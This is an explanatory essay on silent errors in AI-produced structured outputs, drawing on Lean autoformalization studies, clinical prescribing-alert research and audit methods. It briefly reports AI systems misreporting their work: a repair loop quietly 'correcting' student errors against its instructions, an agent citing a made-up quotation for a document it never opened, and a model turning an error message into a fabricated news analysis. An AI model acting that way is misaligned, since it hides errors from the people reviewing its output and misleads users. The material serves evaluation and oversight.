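A model can use Lean's error messages to repair its code, much as it uses a validator's messages to repair a form. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) measured how such repairs affect the code's meaning. GPT-5.2 translated 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean, with and without compiler feedback. The researchers counted a translation as faithful if it compiled and two AI judges each gave it at least 9 out of 10. On a random sample of another system's translations, this test agreed with the majority of three human reviewers in 54 of 59 cases.

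| Outcome for 227 statements | No feedback | Compiler feedback |
|---|---:|---:|
| Compiles and judged faithful | 45 | 127 |
| Compiles but judged unfaithful | 9 | 76 |
| Doesn't compile | 173 | 24 |

Feedback nearly tripled the number of faithful translations, but it also turned many visible errors into silent ones. Visible failures fell by 149 and faithful translations rose by 82. The remaining 67 became code that compiled but had apparently changed the meaning, though the judges probably rejected some of these by mistake. When people reviewed the rejected translations from a version of the system with more tools, they confirmed about four in five as real errors.

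*LeanSide* (2026), a system that checks students' proofs, shows one way this happens. A student left out a transpose (swapping a matrix's rows and columns) and multiplied two matrices whose sizes didn't fit. Lean couldn't compile the step as written, so the system's repair loop corrected the mistake, although its instructions were to preserve the student's meaning even when it was wrong. Experts judged that the system had translated 22 of 117 incorrect steps unfaithfully, compared with 18 of 1,038 correct ones. Twelve cases involved small errors like this one.

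*FaithformBench* (2026) calls this "silent correction". In a checker for students' work, it hides the error the teacher needs to see. A repair loop on a drug order could hide a doctor's mistake in the same way.

A high number of repairs can be a warning sign that a translation is unfaithful. In Zhang and colleagues' runs with compiler feedback, 82.9% of the translations were faithful when the model needed one or two steps, but only 11.5% were when it needed 19 to 24. The finished code doesn't show how many steps the model took, so the developer would have to record the number separately.

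Newer models made far fewer of these errors. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 had no compiler feedback, yet 94.3% and 96.0% of their translations compiled. GPT-5.2, now the only judge, rejected 54 of these. A closer review by two other AI runs, one of them using Opus 5.5 itself, classified only 4 of the 54 as real errors. That review misses roughly one error in six and didn't cover the translations GPT-5.2 had accepted, so the true number of errors is probably somewhat higher.

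### What human reviewers miss

Reviewers in this study often disagreed about whether a translation was faithful. One statement concerned a set of matrices that is closed under products and inverses. Lean's library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as 0, so the formal version also covered the set containing only the zero matrix, for which the statement is false. Three reviewers graded this translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10.

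Zhang and colleagues report that pairs of reviewers agreed 70% to 75% of the time on 69 translations the AI judge had rejected. A majority of reviewers also accepted two translations that Lean later confirmed were wrong. One of them had dropped the condition *a* ≤ *b*, without which the statement is false. The reviewers were looking for this kind of mistake and had the original statement beside the code.

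In ordinary work, a reviewer often sees a program's verdict along with the output. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) tested how that verdict affects what people notice. Automation bias means relying on a computer's cues instead of looking for and weighing the information oneself.

The participants were 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree. Each student entered drug lists for nine invented patient cases into a simulated prescribing system. Every list contained one error serious enough to matter, such as a drug the patient should never have. The software gave no alerts in three cases, correctly warned about the error in another three, and missed the error but warned about a safe drug in the remaining three.

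| Share of cases (%) | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Student missed the real error | 49.1 | 8.3 | 77.8 |
| Student left out a safe drug | 7.4 | 5.3 | 64.3 |

Students missed more errors with a faulty checker than with no checker. Without one, they knew they had to look for errors themselves, and they caught about half. When the checker failed to flag a dangerous drug, they caught fewer than a quarter of the errors, even though the researchers had told them that its alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check the built-in drug reference.

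(The paper expresses the changes as 28.7% more missed errors and 56.9% more safe drugs left out. These are differences in percentage points. The relative increases are larger.)

A faulty checker can still be worth having. Counting every kind of prescribing error, the students made 320 without alerts, 132 with correct ones and 597 with wrong ones, over the same number of cases. If the alerts are right in a share *a* of cases, they reduce the total when

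$$132a + 597(1-a) < 320 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad a > 0.60$$

So alerts that were right more than about 60% of the time would have reduced errors, assuming the students behaved the same way however reliable the software was. They might not have, since Lyell and colleagues cite earlier research in which people became more prone to automation bias as automation became more accurate, so the rare failures were harder to catch.

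A reviewer who sees that an AI output passed validation is in much the same position as a student who sees no alert. The validator may have checked only that the dose was a number. Lyell and colleagues write that attempts to counter automation bias, including prompts to verify, have had little success, so telling reviewers exactly which rules the output passed seems sensible but may not help much. In some experiments, people opened all the information they needed and still accepted the wrong advice.

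The experiment used students with little experience, and no real patient depended on their choices, so the percentages don't carry over to hospital wards. But qualified clinicians make similar mistakes. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of heart recordings that a computer had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, and some patients received drugs they didn't need.

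None of these results isolates the effect of a tidy format. The screen layout in the prescribing experiment stayed the same throughout, so the differences came from the alerts. The reviewers of Lean translations saw only code, with no free-text version for comparison. The Sydney audit found a 13.4% detection rate but doesn't show why staff missed the rest. A reviewer might accept a wrong form because it looks neat, because it passed an automated check, because they think computers are generally right, or because forty more are waiting. Neatness could plausibly add to the problem, but the evidence here is about trust in automated advice.

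### Why clinicians override alerts

The opposite problem is a check that people ignore. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found that clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports that software at two Saudi hospitals raised 4.4 million alerts on 5.1 million drug orders. For inpatients, there were more than three alerts per drug. Clinicians overrode 95% of them and recorded no reason for 37.7%.

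Many of these overrides were right, so the figures don't necessarily show negligence. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, experts judged between 29.4% and 100% of overrides appropriate. Clinicians often explained that the patient had taken the drug before without trouble, or that they would monitor the patient. Overrides of allergy alerts were usually justified, but the share of drug-interaction overrides that were justified ranged from 0% to 95%.

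Some alerts fire because their rules are faulty. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes one meant for staff admitting a patient to hospital, which also appeared when an outpatient clinician opened the patient's record.

The danger is that overriding becomes a habit. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that clinicians who see too many false alerts may also dismiss the true ones. A formula that Zhang and colleagues apply to their AI judge shows how quickly false alerts can take over. Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *m* the share of wrong outputs that a check misses, and *f* the share of correct outputs that it flags by mistake. Then

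$$\text{share of alerts that are right} = \frac{e(1-m)}{e(1-m) + (1-e)f}$$

Suppose the check misses 10% of wrong outputs and flags 10% of correct ones. If 30% of outputs are wrong, 79% of its alerts are right, but if only 1% are wrong, that falls to 8%. A reviewer then has to open about twelve flagged outputs to find one real error, and will probably stop taking the alerts seriously. This fits what happened when GPT-5.2 judged the newer models. As AI outputs improve, a check needs a much lower rate of false alarms for reviewers to keep paying attention to it.

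Prescribing alerts help on the whole. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* found that almost all the studies it reviewed reported better prescribing. One of the exceptions was an attempt to stop clinicians from overriding an alert.

### An alert that was almost impossible to override

Warfarin, a blood thinner, is more likely to cause bleeding when taken with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. At the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania, pharmacists phoned clinicians who ordered the two together, but some kept ordering the combination. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a trial of a stricter measure.

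Starting in August 2006, Brian Strom and colleagues randomly assigned almost 2,000 clinicians at two hospitals to two groups. For one group, the software blocked the second drug and displayed a message that the combination was prohibited except in urgent cases. Clinicians could get past the block only by calling the pharmacy or by entering one particular reason, the prevention of a type of pneumonia. They entered that reason seven times during the trial. The other group continued with the pharmacists' phone calls.

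The researchers counted an alert as successful if the clinician didn't order the drug again within ten minutes. That happened after 57.2% of the 194 alerts, compared with 13.5% of the 148 occasions in the comparison group when the software recorded that an alert would have appeared. The effect was greatest in the first three months and then declined, though the groups still differed at the end.

The hospital's ethics board was at first so sure the alert would work that it questioned whether withholding it from half of the clinicians was ethical. It then stopped the trial early because four patients in the group with the alert had treatment delayed or missed. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient never received it as a preventive treatment. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three days. The four patients' records showed no infection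 or blood clot that the delays could have caused, but the board considered the risk too great.

In these four cases, the rule worked as written but blocked or delayed treatment the patient needed. A validator that automatically rejects AI outputs can likewise block correct answers.

It remains unclear whether the alert did more good than harm. Strom and Schinnar note that answering this would require checking the records of patients who received both drugs to see how many had bled. The trial measured how often clinicians changed their orders, but nobody had counted the bleeds those changes prevented.

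## Testing for the trade before a format is adopted

Before anyone relies on a format, its developer can test whether it turns visible errors into silent ones. The developer runs the same cases through several versions of the format and scores every answer against a known correct one. Small mismatches in the prompts, cases or scoring can make the result misleading.

### Four versions of one task

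Suppose a clinic wants a model to fill in the allergy-risk form from transcripts of consultations. It could test four versions:

| Version | Schema in the prompt | "Unknown" allowed | Software enforces the schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | No | Yes | No |
| Requested form | Yes | No | No |
| Requested form with escape value | Yes | Yes | No |
| Enforced form with escape value | Yes | Yes | Yes |

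Comparing free text with the requested form measures the effect of asking for a form that has no place for "unknown". The next comparison measures the effect of adding that escape value, and the last measures the effect of enforcement alone. If the clinic compared an enforced form without "unknown" to a requested form with it, it couldn't tell whether a change in the results came from enforcement or from the missing value. A developer who plans to enforce a form without escape values should test that as a fifth version, as Usman did in *PhantomFill*.

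The last two versions need the same prompt. Nguyen and colleagues tested eleven models and found that most of the apparent damage from enforcement came from comparing different prompts and output formats. Lee and colleagues excluded enforcement with a prompt that doesn't mention the format, because it produced incoherent output.

Length limits can also distort test results. *Inference for Reasoning Models* reports an early accuracy of 27.2% for a Qwen model, which was too low to believe. The cause was a length limit that cut off the model's reasoning, not the output format.

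### Cases with an answer and cases without one

Most test cases should resemble ordinary work and contain the answer. The clinic also needs cases where the honest answer is "unknown". It can make them by taking a transcript in which the doctor and patient discuss allergic reactions and deleting that passage. This gives two nearly identical transcripts with different correct answers:

| Transcript | Model gives a risk level | Model answers "unknown" |
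|---|---|---|
| Passage present | Correct, if the level is right | Excessive refusal |
| Passage deleted | Invention | Correct |

The clinic needs to test the model on both shortened and complete transcripts, because a model that always answers "unknown" would get full marks on the shortened ones and be useless on the complete ones.

Nearly valid inputs make better test cases than gibberish. In the pizza-ordering study by Ahmed and colleagues, the larger model rejected gibberish almost every time with every notation. When real orders contained one unknown word, it rejected between 86% and 96% of them, depending on the notation. A test using only gibberish would have overstated the model's reliability.

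Two people should write the correct answers independently, before they see any model's output. Even a careful answer key will contain doubtful entries. Barali and Paudel each recounted the items in 40 of their documents without looking at the key, and their counts matched it on 35 and 38 documents. A doubtful entry usually affects every format's score equally, so it has little effect on a comparison between formats. But a key that is wrong in 5% of cases is too inaccurate for measuring a silent error rate of 1%.

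### Scoring the content

A scoring program may accept an answer in one format and reject the same answer in another. Lee and colleagues first scored 500 mathematics problems with a program that gave no credit for "x = 3, x = 5, x = 7" because the key had "3,5,7". An AI judge later accepted answers that the program had rejected in 3.3% of free-text cases and 10.5% of cases in Markdown, a notation for headings and lists. With the judge, the average loss from formatting fell from 10.1 points to 6.6, so about a third of the apparent loss had come from the scoring.

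AI judges can favor a format more strongly than people do. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five AI judges on pairs of answers with the same content, one in Markdown and one in plain prose. On a sample of 30 pairs, four of the judges preferred Markdown 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators preferred it 57% of the time on average.

The clinic can avoid much of this by converting every answer into the same plain list of facts, shuffling the lists, and scoring them without format labels. This is easy with forms, but with free text a person or another model has to pick out the facts and can make errors, such as recording "medium" when the answer said that the doctor never discussed past reactions. Someone should check a sample of the conversions by hand.

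The clinic also has to decide how to count free-text answers that express doubt. "Probably 250 mg, but please confirm" is wrong if the doctor said 500 mg, but it isn't a silent error, because a pharmacist who reads it knows what to check. The clinic could count such answers with the refusals, as long as it decides this before seeing any results.

A wrong value can also fit the format but be so absurd that a reader would notice it, such as a dose of 50,000 mg. Ahmed and colleagues counted every readable wrong order as silent, a simple and cautious method that may overcount silent errors. For a closer estimate, the clinic could show pharmacists some of the finished forms without the transcripts and ask them to mark anything odd.

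### What to report

For each version, the clinic should report the shares of correct answers, silent errors, unreadable answers and refusals. It should also report how often the model used "unknown" when the answer was missing from the transcript and how often it did so when the answer was present. The first rate should be high and the second low. A combined rate could look reasonable even if the model used "unknown" on the wrong transcripts.

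Schema validity can't replace these figures. If refusals also fit the schema, then

$$\text{validity} = A + S + R = 1 - U$$

A rise in validity means only that more answers were readable. In *The Constraint Tax*, enforcing the format raised the validity of Qwen2.5-3B's answers from 82.6% to 98.9%, but its silent errors on the same problems rose from 43.6% to 75.2%.

The calendar test in that paper shows how little a schema may require of a valid answer. The schema accepted any positive whole number of minutes as the length of a meeting. Separate results for each field would have shown the developer that the durations were wrong.

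### Comparing formats case by case

Suppose the clinic runs 1,000 cases through two formats. Format A makes 80 silent errors and Format B makes 65. Whether this is good evidence for B depends on how far the errors overlap:

| Silent errors (invented) | Much overlap | Little overlap |
|---|---:|---:|
| In both formats | 60 | 10 |
| Only in Format A | 20 | 70 |
| Only in Format B | 5 | 55 |

The usual tool for this comparison is McNemar's test. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) gives the formula as

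$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b - c| - 1)^2}{b + c}$$

Here *b* and *c* are the numbers of cases that went wrong in only one of the two formats. If the formats were equally good, chance would produce a value above 3.84 less than 5% of the time. With much overlap the result is 7.84, which is fairly strong evidence that B is better. With little overlap it is 1.57, which could easily be luck. The totals are 80 and 65 in both columns, so you can't distinguish the two situations from the totals alone.

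Cases with the same outcome in both formats don't enter the formula, because they carry no information about the difference. So if the clinic has thousands of real transcripts and no answer key, it can run both formats and write correct answers only where the outputs disagree. It would learn which format makes more errors, but not how many errors they share.

Comparing in pairs also requires fewer cases. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) examined 40 comparisons between models on public leaderboards. In the median comparison, the standard formula for separate samples required 2.15 times as many questions as a paired test.

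Some answers would change even if the clinic ran the same format twice. Barali and Paudel set their models to always pick the most probable token, but when they sent the same prompts again, their verdict on whether the list was too long still changed for up to 3.0% of prompts on their own hardware and 8.0% on Amazon's service. The clinic should therefore run one format twice to measure this variation. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls a comparison between two samples of the same model a null test.

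Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how freely a model picks less probable tokens, reduces this randomness. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) advises against doing so unless the purpose is to study the model at the lower setting. At a low enough temperature, a model with a 60% chance of answering a question correctly would get it right every time, and one with a 40% chance would always get it wrong. Scores would vary less between repeated runs but more from question to question.

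Repeating each case and averaging the results is safer. In one of Miller's examples, two answers per case reduce the variance of the overall score by a third, and four reduce it by half. But repetitions don't count as new cases, and neither do ten orders from one consultation, because they tend to be right or wrong together. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error.

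### Pricing the errors

One format may make fewer silent errors and more visible ones, so someone has to decide how many phone calls it is worth making to prevent one wrong dose. Let *r* be the cost of a silent error divided by the cost of a visible one, and let *V* be the share of visible errors, *U* + *R*. Measured in visible errors, the cost per output is *rS* + *V*. A format with fewer silent errors but more visible ones is cheaper when

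$$r > \frac{\text{extra visible errors}}{\text{silent errors avoided}}$$

In the pizza-ordering study, the larger model made 14.9% silent and 3.5% visible errors with JSON. With plain words it made 4.5% silent and 8.0% visible errors:

$$r > \frac{8.0 - 3.5}{14.9 - 4.5} = \frac{4.5}{10.4} \approx 0.43$$

Plain words are therefore a better choice than JSON unless a visible error does more than about 2.3 times as much harm as a silent one. That could be true of an overnight job that stops at the first unreadable answer and produces only rough statistics, but it is hard to imagine for food orders.

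The conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figures. Silent error rates varied between training runs by about 1.3 points for JSON and 1.5 points for plain words. If JSON's rate were lower by that much and the rate for plain words higher, the threshold would rise only to 0.59. The smaller model's threshold was 0.25.

The choice between the dataset's native notation and terse symbols is closer. Terse symbols had a silent error rate 2.0 points lower but a visible error rate 8.2 points higher, so they are cheaper only if *r* is above 4.1. If remaking a pizza cost four times as much as asking the customer again, the native notation would cost 45.1 units per 100 orders, terse symbols 45.3, and plain words 26.

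In the invented table at the start, Format 2 got 30 more orders right than free text did. Yet it would be the more expensive choice if a silent error cost over 1.6 times as much as a visible one. Format 1 would be the cheapest of the three at any ratio, because it had the fewest silent errors and almost as few visible ones as Format 2. (Strictly, Format 2 would win if silent errors cost less than a sixth as much as visible ones.)

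A clinic may want a separate threshold for each field rather than a single ratio, because a wrong dose matters more than a wrong reason and an automatic retry takes less effort than a phone call. A retry can also produce a silent error, but even if every visible failure with plain words became one, the total silent error rate would be 12.5%, still below JSON's 14.9% before any retries.

### How many cases

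If a share *p* of outputs are silently wrong, the chance that *n* independent cases contain at least one silent error is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

For an error rate of 1%, the clinic needs enough cases to bring 0.99 to the power of *n* down to 0.05:

$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1$$

If silent errors occur in 1% of cases, a test of 299 cases has a 95% chance of including at least one. For an error rate of 10%, 29 cases are enough, but a rate of 0.1% requires 2,995.

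A test that finds no errors only puts an upper limit on the error rate. After *n* cases without an error, the 95% upper limit is about 3/*n*, because a higher rate would produce that result less than 5% of the time. After 300 clean cases, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, which would mean 100 silent errors a day at a service that handles 10,000 daily orders. GPT-5.5 invented nothing in 40 trials when Usman's form had escape values, so the rule gives an upper limit of 7.5%. Usman uses a slightly more cautious method and reports 9%.

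Comparing two formats usually takes more cases than finding a first error. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% level, Kotawala's formula for paired results becomes

$$n \approx 7.85 \times \frac{d - \delta^2}{\delta^2}$$

where $\delta$ is the difference between the two silent error rates and *d* is the share of cases that go silently wrong in exactly one format. Suppose one format has a rate of 1% and the other 2%. If every error in the better format also occurs in the worse one, *d* is 1% and the clinic needs about 780 cases. If the errors never coincide, *d* is 3% and it needs about 2,350.

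Standard calculators can get the required number of questions wrong by a factor of two. In Kotawala's example, which compares accuracies of 65% and 60%, the correct number is 1,028. Three of five common formulas and programs lead to 515 if the user starts with their result for separate samples and then applies the textbook adjustment for pairing.

### Changing one feature at a time

If the form does worse than free text, the next step is to find out which part is responsible. The clinic can change one feature, rerun the same cases, and compare each case's results before and after the change.

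| Change | Possible result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the list | More answers change than between two identical runs | The order of the options decides some cases |
| Remove the default | Fewer entries match the old default when the source contradicts it | The default was overriding the source |
| Make the field optional | Fewer inventions, but more missing answers | The requirement forced guesses and also prompted some correct answers |

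#### Shuffle the list

If a multiple-choice test lists the options in only one order, a model can get the right answer by luck. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* describes a small model, Phi-3-mini, that was asked which type of energy a radiator gives off. It answered correctly when "heat" was the first option. When the researchers rotated the list, it chose whichever option had moved to the top: first "electrical", then "solar", then "light".

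Rotating the answer options through every position shows whether a model's accuracy depends on their order. The specialised decision model in *Maya a1* was right 77.1% of the time when the correct option came first and 67.0% when it came last. If the correct answers in a test happened to be near the top of the list, the test would overstate the model's accuracy.

Options that nobody would choose can matter too. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) used questions with 20 options, of which three were serious candidates, and shuffled different parts of the list:

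| Answers that changed (%) | Qwen3-8B | Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---:|---:|
| All 20 options shuffled | 17.8 | 11.0 |
| Only the three candidates shuffled | 14.0 | 7.2 |
| Only the other 17 shuffled | 15.3 | 6.0 |

The last test rearranged only the options that the models had given almost no chance of being right. The candidates kept their places and letters, yet about as many answers changed as when the candidates themselves were moved. A clinic that rearranges the rarely used drugs in a menu should therefore test the common ones again.

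#### Remove the default

To test the default route in the amoxicillin form, the clinic needs three groups of transcripts: those where the doctor says to take the drug by mouth, those where the doctor orders an injection, and those that mention no route. If removing "oral" as the default leads to fewer oral orders in the injection group, the default was causing silent errors. More blanks in the group with no stated route would suggest that the model had been copying the default.

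If "oral" keeps appearing in that group, the model may be inferring it from how amoxicillin is usually taken. Replacing the default with an unlikely value such as "intramuscular" helps separate these explanations. If that value starts to appear in orders where the doctor named no route, the model is almost certainly taking it from the schema.

#### Make the field optional

This test needs both complete and shortened transcripts. If the model stops inventing values for the shortened ones and still fills in the complete ones correctly, the field probably shouldn't be required. If it also starts leaving out answers that are in the transcript, an escape value such as "unknown" may be better, because the model must still enter something and the pharmacist can tell "unknown" from an oversight.

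Any edit to a schema can change some answers, whatever the edit's content, so each test also needs a harmless edit of about the same size for comparison. Barali and Paudel, for example, used a maximum list length as the harmless edit to compare with their minimum.

The clinic should then test the final form as a whole, because features can interact. For example, making the route field optional may have no effect if it still defaults to "oral".

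### Test cases and real cases

A test needs plenty of transcripts with missing answers, but these may be rare in practice. From each of nine sets of documents, Barali and Paudel chose up to 15 for each number of true items, so their results don't show how often a real list would fall short of its minimum. To estimate the silent error rate in real use, the clinic has to weight its results. If *q* is the share of real cases where the answer is missing, then

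$$S_{\text{real}} = q \times S_{\text{missing}} + (1 - q) \times S_{\text{present}}$$

Suppose the model makes silent errors in 20% of cases with a missing answer and 2% of the others. If half of the test cases have a missing answer, the silent error rate in the test will be 11%. If only 5% of real consultations have one, the rate in practice will be 2.9%. The clinic can estimate this share, *q*, by reading a random sample of recent transcripts.

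Real people also phrase requests in ways that generated test cases don't. Ahmed and colleagues trained their models on orders generated by a program and tested them on orders written by people. The models refused some orders that began with a story, such as one from a customer who had friends coming over and needed five pizzas. At least 96% of the refused orders contained a word that never appeared in the program's orders, compared with 81% of the orders that the models answered. Testing on orders from the same program would have missed most of these refusals.

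Results from a different model are a poor substitute for a test, because in *Inference for Reasoning Models* enforcing JSON barely affected one model and badly hurt another. *The Constraint Tax* recommends recording the exact model, schema, decoding software and hardware, since changing any of them can alter the results. The clinic should keep its cases and answer key so it can repeat the whole test whenever its supplier releases a new model.

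## Finding silent errors once a format is in use

An error log records problems that software detects, such as broken JSON, a missing field or a refusal. A silent error produces none of these, so a log of validation failures would have missed the wrong values that Singh and colleagues found in schema-valid answers.

Incident reports depend on someone noticing an error and writing it up. The National Quality Forum's *Measure Worksheet 2723* cites an analysis of voluntary reports from 120 institutions, which found an average of 9 wrong-patient orders per institution over seven months. (A wrong-patient order is one that a clinician enters in another patient's record by mistake.) A search of order records at Montefiore Medical Center put the number there at 5,246 in one year, or about 1,300 for each of its four hospitals. The difference between these figures exaggerates how many errors the reports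 miss, because the search looks for orders that clinicians cancelled within minutes, which few people would report.

Automated tests can also miss silent errors. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, studied 22 failures over eight weeks in a personal-assistant system that had 4,286 unit tests and 827 other checks. In one case, a bug saved a web error message where the system expected data. The language model turned the message into an analysis of a "crisis" at the AI company Hugging Face, and the system sent this to the user as a routine digest, even though every test passed. About 70% of the silent failures were found only because a person looked at the output, after 13 hours to 60 days. The study covers one system, which Wu runs, and can't include failures that nobody has noticed.

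Models rarely notice silent errors themselves. In *SilentProbe*, Li and colleagues found that models detected 12% of the silent failures in the services they called and repaired none.

### Audits that start from the source

To audit the drug orders described earlier, a clinic could draw 200 at random each month and give a reviewer only the transcripts. The reviewer writes down what the doctor ordered, then fills in a blank form. Someone else compares this form with the original field by field and checks the transcript wherever they differ, since the reviewer may be wrong.

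The reviewer should read the transcript before seeing the model's answer. Someone who has just read "250 mg" may accept an old dose of 250 in the transcript as a match, as a simple text search would. A reviewer who starts from the model's completed form also has no reason to look for a drug it leaves out. The free notes matter because the form has no place for an instruction like "only start it if you're no better by Friday".

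*What Quality Engineers Need to Know About Generative AI* (2026) recommends judging each field separately. In its two applications, models did well on facts such as a car's manufacturer, but reviewers gave some classification fields much lower ratings. An overall accuracy figure would have hidden this difference. Reviewers also found problems with how the fields were defined, which a better model wouldn't necessarily fix.

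An audit therefore needs a way to record faults in the form itself. In *Configurable Clinical Information Extraction with Agentic RAG* (2026), reviewers of a lymphoma registry with 74 AI-filled fields had a category for rejecting an entry because the field's options didn't match clinical reality. They could also reject an entry because the model had missed or invented something.

Random audits are weakest at finding rare errors. If 0.5% of orders are silently wrong, a sample of 200 will contain one on average, and has a 37% chance of containing none. An audit also can't find mistakes in the source, such as a transcript that has "fifteen" where the doctor said "fifty".

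The clinic can find more errors by reviewing suspicious orders more often, as long as it keeps sampling the others. Here is an invented example with 10,000 orders:

| Group | Orders | Reviewed | Errors found | Estimated errors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged by some check | 500 | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| Not flagged | 9,500 | 100 | 1 | 95 |

Nearly half of the estimated errors are in orders that no check had flagged. The estimate of 95 errors in that group is very uncertain, because finding one error in a sample of 100 orders is compatible with anything from 2 or 3 errors in the group to about 500. But a clinic that reviewed only flagged orders would have no estimate for the group.

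### Traces of correction

People often notice a wrong order just after placing it, and the correction stays in the software's records. Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, searched for this sequence:

1. A clinician places an order for one patient.
2. The same clinician cancels it within ten minutes.
3. Within another ten minutes, the clinician places the order for a different patient.

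Of 223 such events, 170 (76.2%) turned out to be wrong-patient orders. This search produced the Montefiore figure of 5,246. It also found enough events to test remedies in a randomized trial with 4,028 clinicians. An alert asking them to verify the patient's identity reduced the odds of a withdrawn and re-entered order by 16%, and requiring them to re-enter the patient's identification reduced the odds by 40%.

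*A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* (Spector, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers check these signals by phoning the clinician within six hours and asking open questions about what happened. In these calls, clinicians blamed interruptions for 80.6% of wrong-patient orders and a click on a neighbouring name for only 10.6%, although earlier surveys and focus groups had pointed to misclicks.

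The same search can find other errors if the clinician re-enters the order for the same patient with one detail changed. *Develop and Validate Health IT Safety Measures to Capture Violations* (Adelman, 2022) reports that 76.7% of flagged dose changes, 85.2% of flagged route changes and 87.3% of flagged frequency changes were real errors. Many of the false alarms were reasonable changes of plan, for instance after a new laboratory result.

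A longer time window yields more events, but a slightly smaller share of them are errors. For changed frequencies, Spector and colleagues got 5,643 events in a year when they allowed five minutes for the cancellation and two for the new order, and about 90% of the events they checked were errors. When they allowed 30 minutes and ten minutes, they got 13,186 events, and 86% of those they checked were errors.

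Some hospital software also lets clinicians mark a cancelled order as a mistake and give a reason. *Automated search methods for identifying wrong patient order entry* (Garrod, Fox and Rutter, 2023) reviewed 15 studies of automated searches. Between 70% and 93% of the medication orders that clinicians marked this way were real errors, but in one study the reason "wrong patient" was accurate only about 48% of the time.

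All these searches miss errors that nobody noticed, which is a serious limitation. The 76.2% is the share of signals that were errors, so it doesn't show how many errors left no signal. Kneifati-Hayek, Geist and colleagues (2023), in *Retrospective cohort study of wrong-patient imaging order errors*, tried to estimate how many errors escape. Among 293,039 orders for scans involving radiation, they counted 151 wrong-patient orders, of which clinicians had withdrawn 148 and 3 (2%) had reached the patient. But the 3 came from reports to a state system, so neither count would include a wrong scan that nobody noticed.

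This blind spot can make a worse form look better. Suppose clinicians make 100 errors a month and correct 80 of them. A redesign raises errors to 120 but makes them harder to notice, so clinicians correct only 60. Corrections fall by a quarter, while uncorrected errors triple from 20 to 60.

AI agents can leave similar traces. An agent might book an appointment for the wrong patient, cancel it two steps later and book it again. A program could search the agent's records for such reversals. *CodeTracer* (2026), a tool for finding where coding agents went wrong, counts how many later stages undo or repeat the work of an earlier one.

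Many agent errors are never followed by a correction in the record. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, examined 1,403 errors in records of agents using websites and office software. In one, an agent typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of an airline's departure field, but noticed on the next step. The agents recovered from 725 errors (52%), and in 553 cases (39%) the record showed the agent recognizing the problem. They never recovered from the other 678, so a search for corrections would miss nearly half of the errors. The agents used models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, and newer models may recover more often.

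A model that fills in a form in a single call has no later step where it can undo a mistake, so the traces of its errors come from people's corrections, such as a pharmacist changing 250 mg to 500 mg before approving the order. The clinic can find these edits only if its software keeps the model's original answer.

Steps missing from the record can also reveal a problem. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) describes an agent extracting values from product datasheets. On one system, the enforced schema blocked the token that begins a tool call, so the model couldn't open the document. It filled in the form anyway and cited a made-up quotation as its source. The value was right, so the accuracy score didn't reveal the problem, but the record contained no tool calls.

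### Planted cases

The Leapfrog Group, a US patient-safety organization, tests whether hospital software catches dangerous drug orders. *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems* (Classen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2020) describes the test. A hospital enters invented patients, with diagnoses and laboratory results, into its own software. A clinician then orders drugs for them, many of which would cause serious harm, and records whether the software gives a warning or blocks the order. Almost all the dangerous orders come from real cases in which patients were injured or died. The test also includes harmless orders, and it disqualifies hospitals that report too many alerts on those.

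| Average score (%) | 2009 | 2018 |
|---|---:|---:|
| All dangerous orders | 53.9 | 65.6 |
| Basic checks (such as allergies and single doses) | 69.8 | 85.6 |
| Advanced checks (such as diagnoses and laboratory results) | 29.6 | 46.1 |

After ten years, the average hospital's software still missed about a third of the dangerous orders. It caught 98.4% of the drugs the patient was allergic to, but only 33.2% of those that were unsafe because of the patient's diagnosis. An allergy check only has to match two entries, while a diagnosis check requires knowing more about the patient.

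The averages cover a changing group of hospitals, since the number taking the test grew from 157 to 1,812. Hospitals volunteer for the test and can count the better of two attempts in a year, so the true national average is probably lower.

How a hospital sets up its software seems to matter a lot. According to *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed*, one commercial drug-safety product scored 94% with all its features enabled. Patient Safety Solutions' *Leapfrog, Picklists, and Healthcare IT Vulnerabilities* (2016) describes a study of 41 children's hospitals whose scores ranged from 23% to 91%. Hospitals that had used electronic ordering for longer did no better on their first test, but scores rose by about 4 points a year after that. Taking the test may have helped, since hospitals learned from it what their software had missed.

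To check AI outputs, a clinic can plant transcripts with known answers, which test the model much like the tests before adoption but under everyday conditions. It can also plant completed forms with deliberate errors, which test the validator and the reviewers. The validator needs testing because a broken check looks the same as one that finds nothing wrong. Wu found 67 checks that had been running on empty text for months, and now breaks the system on purpose to confirm that each check responds.

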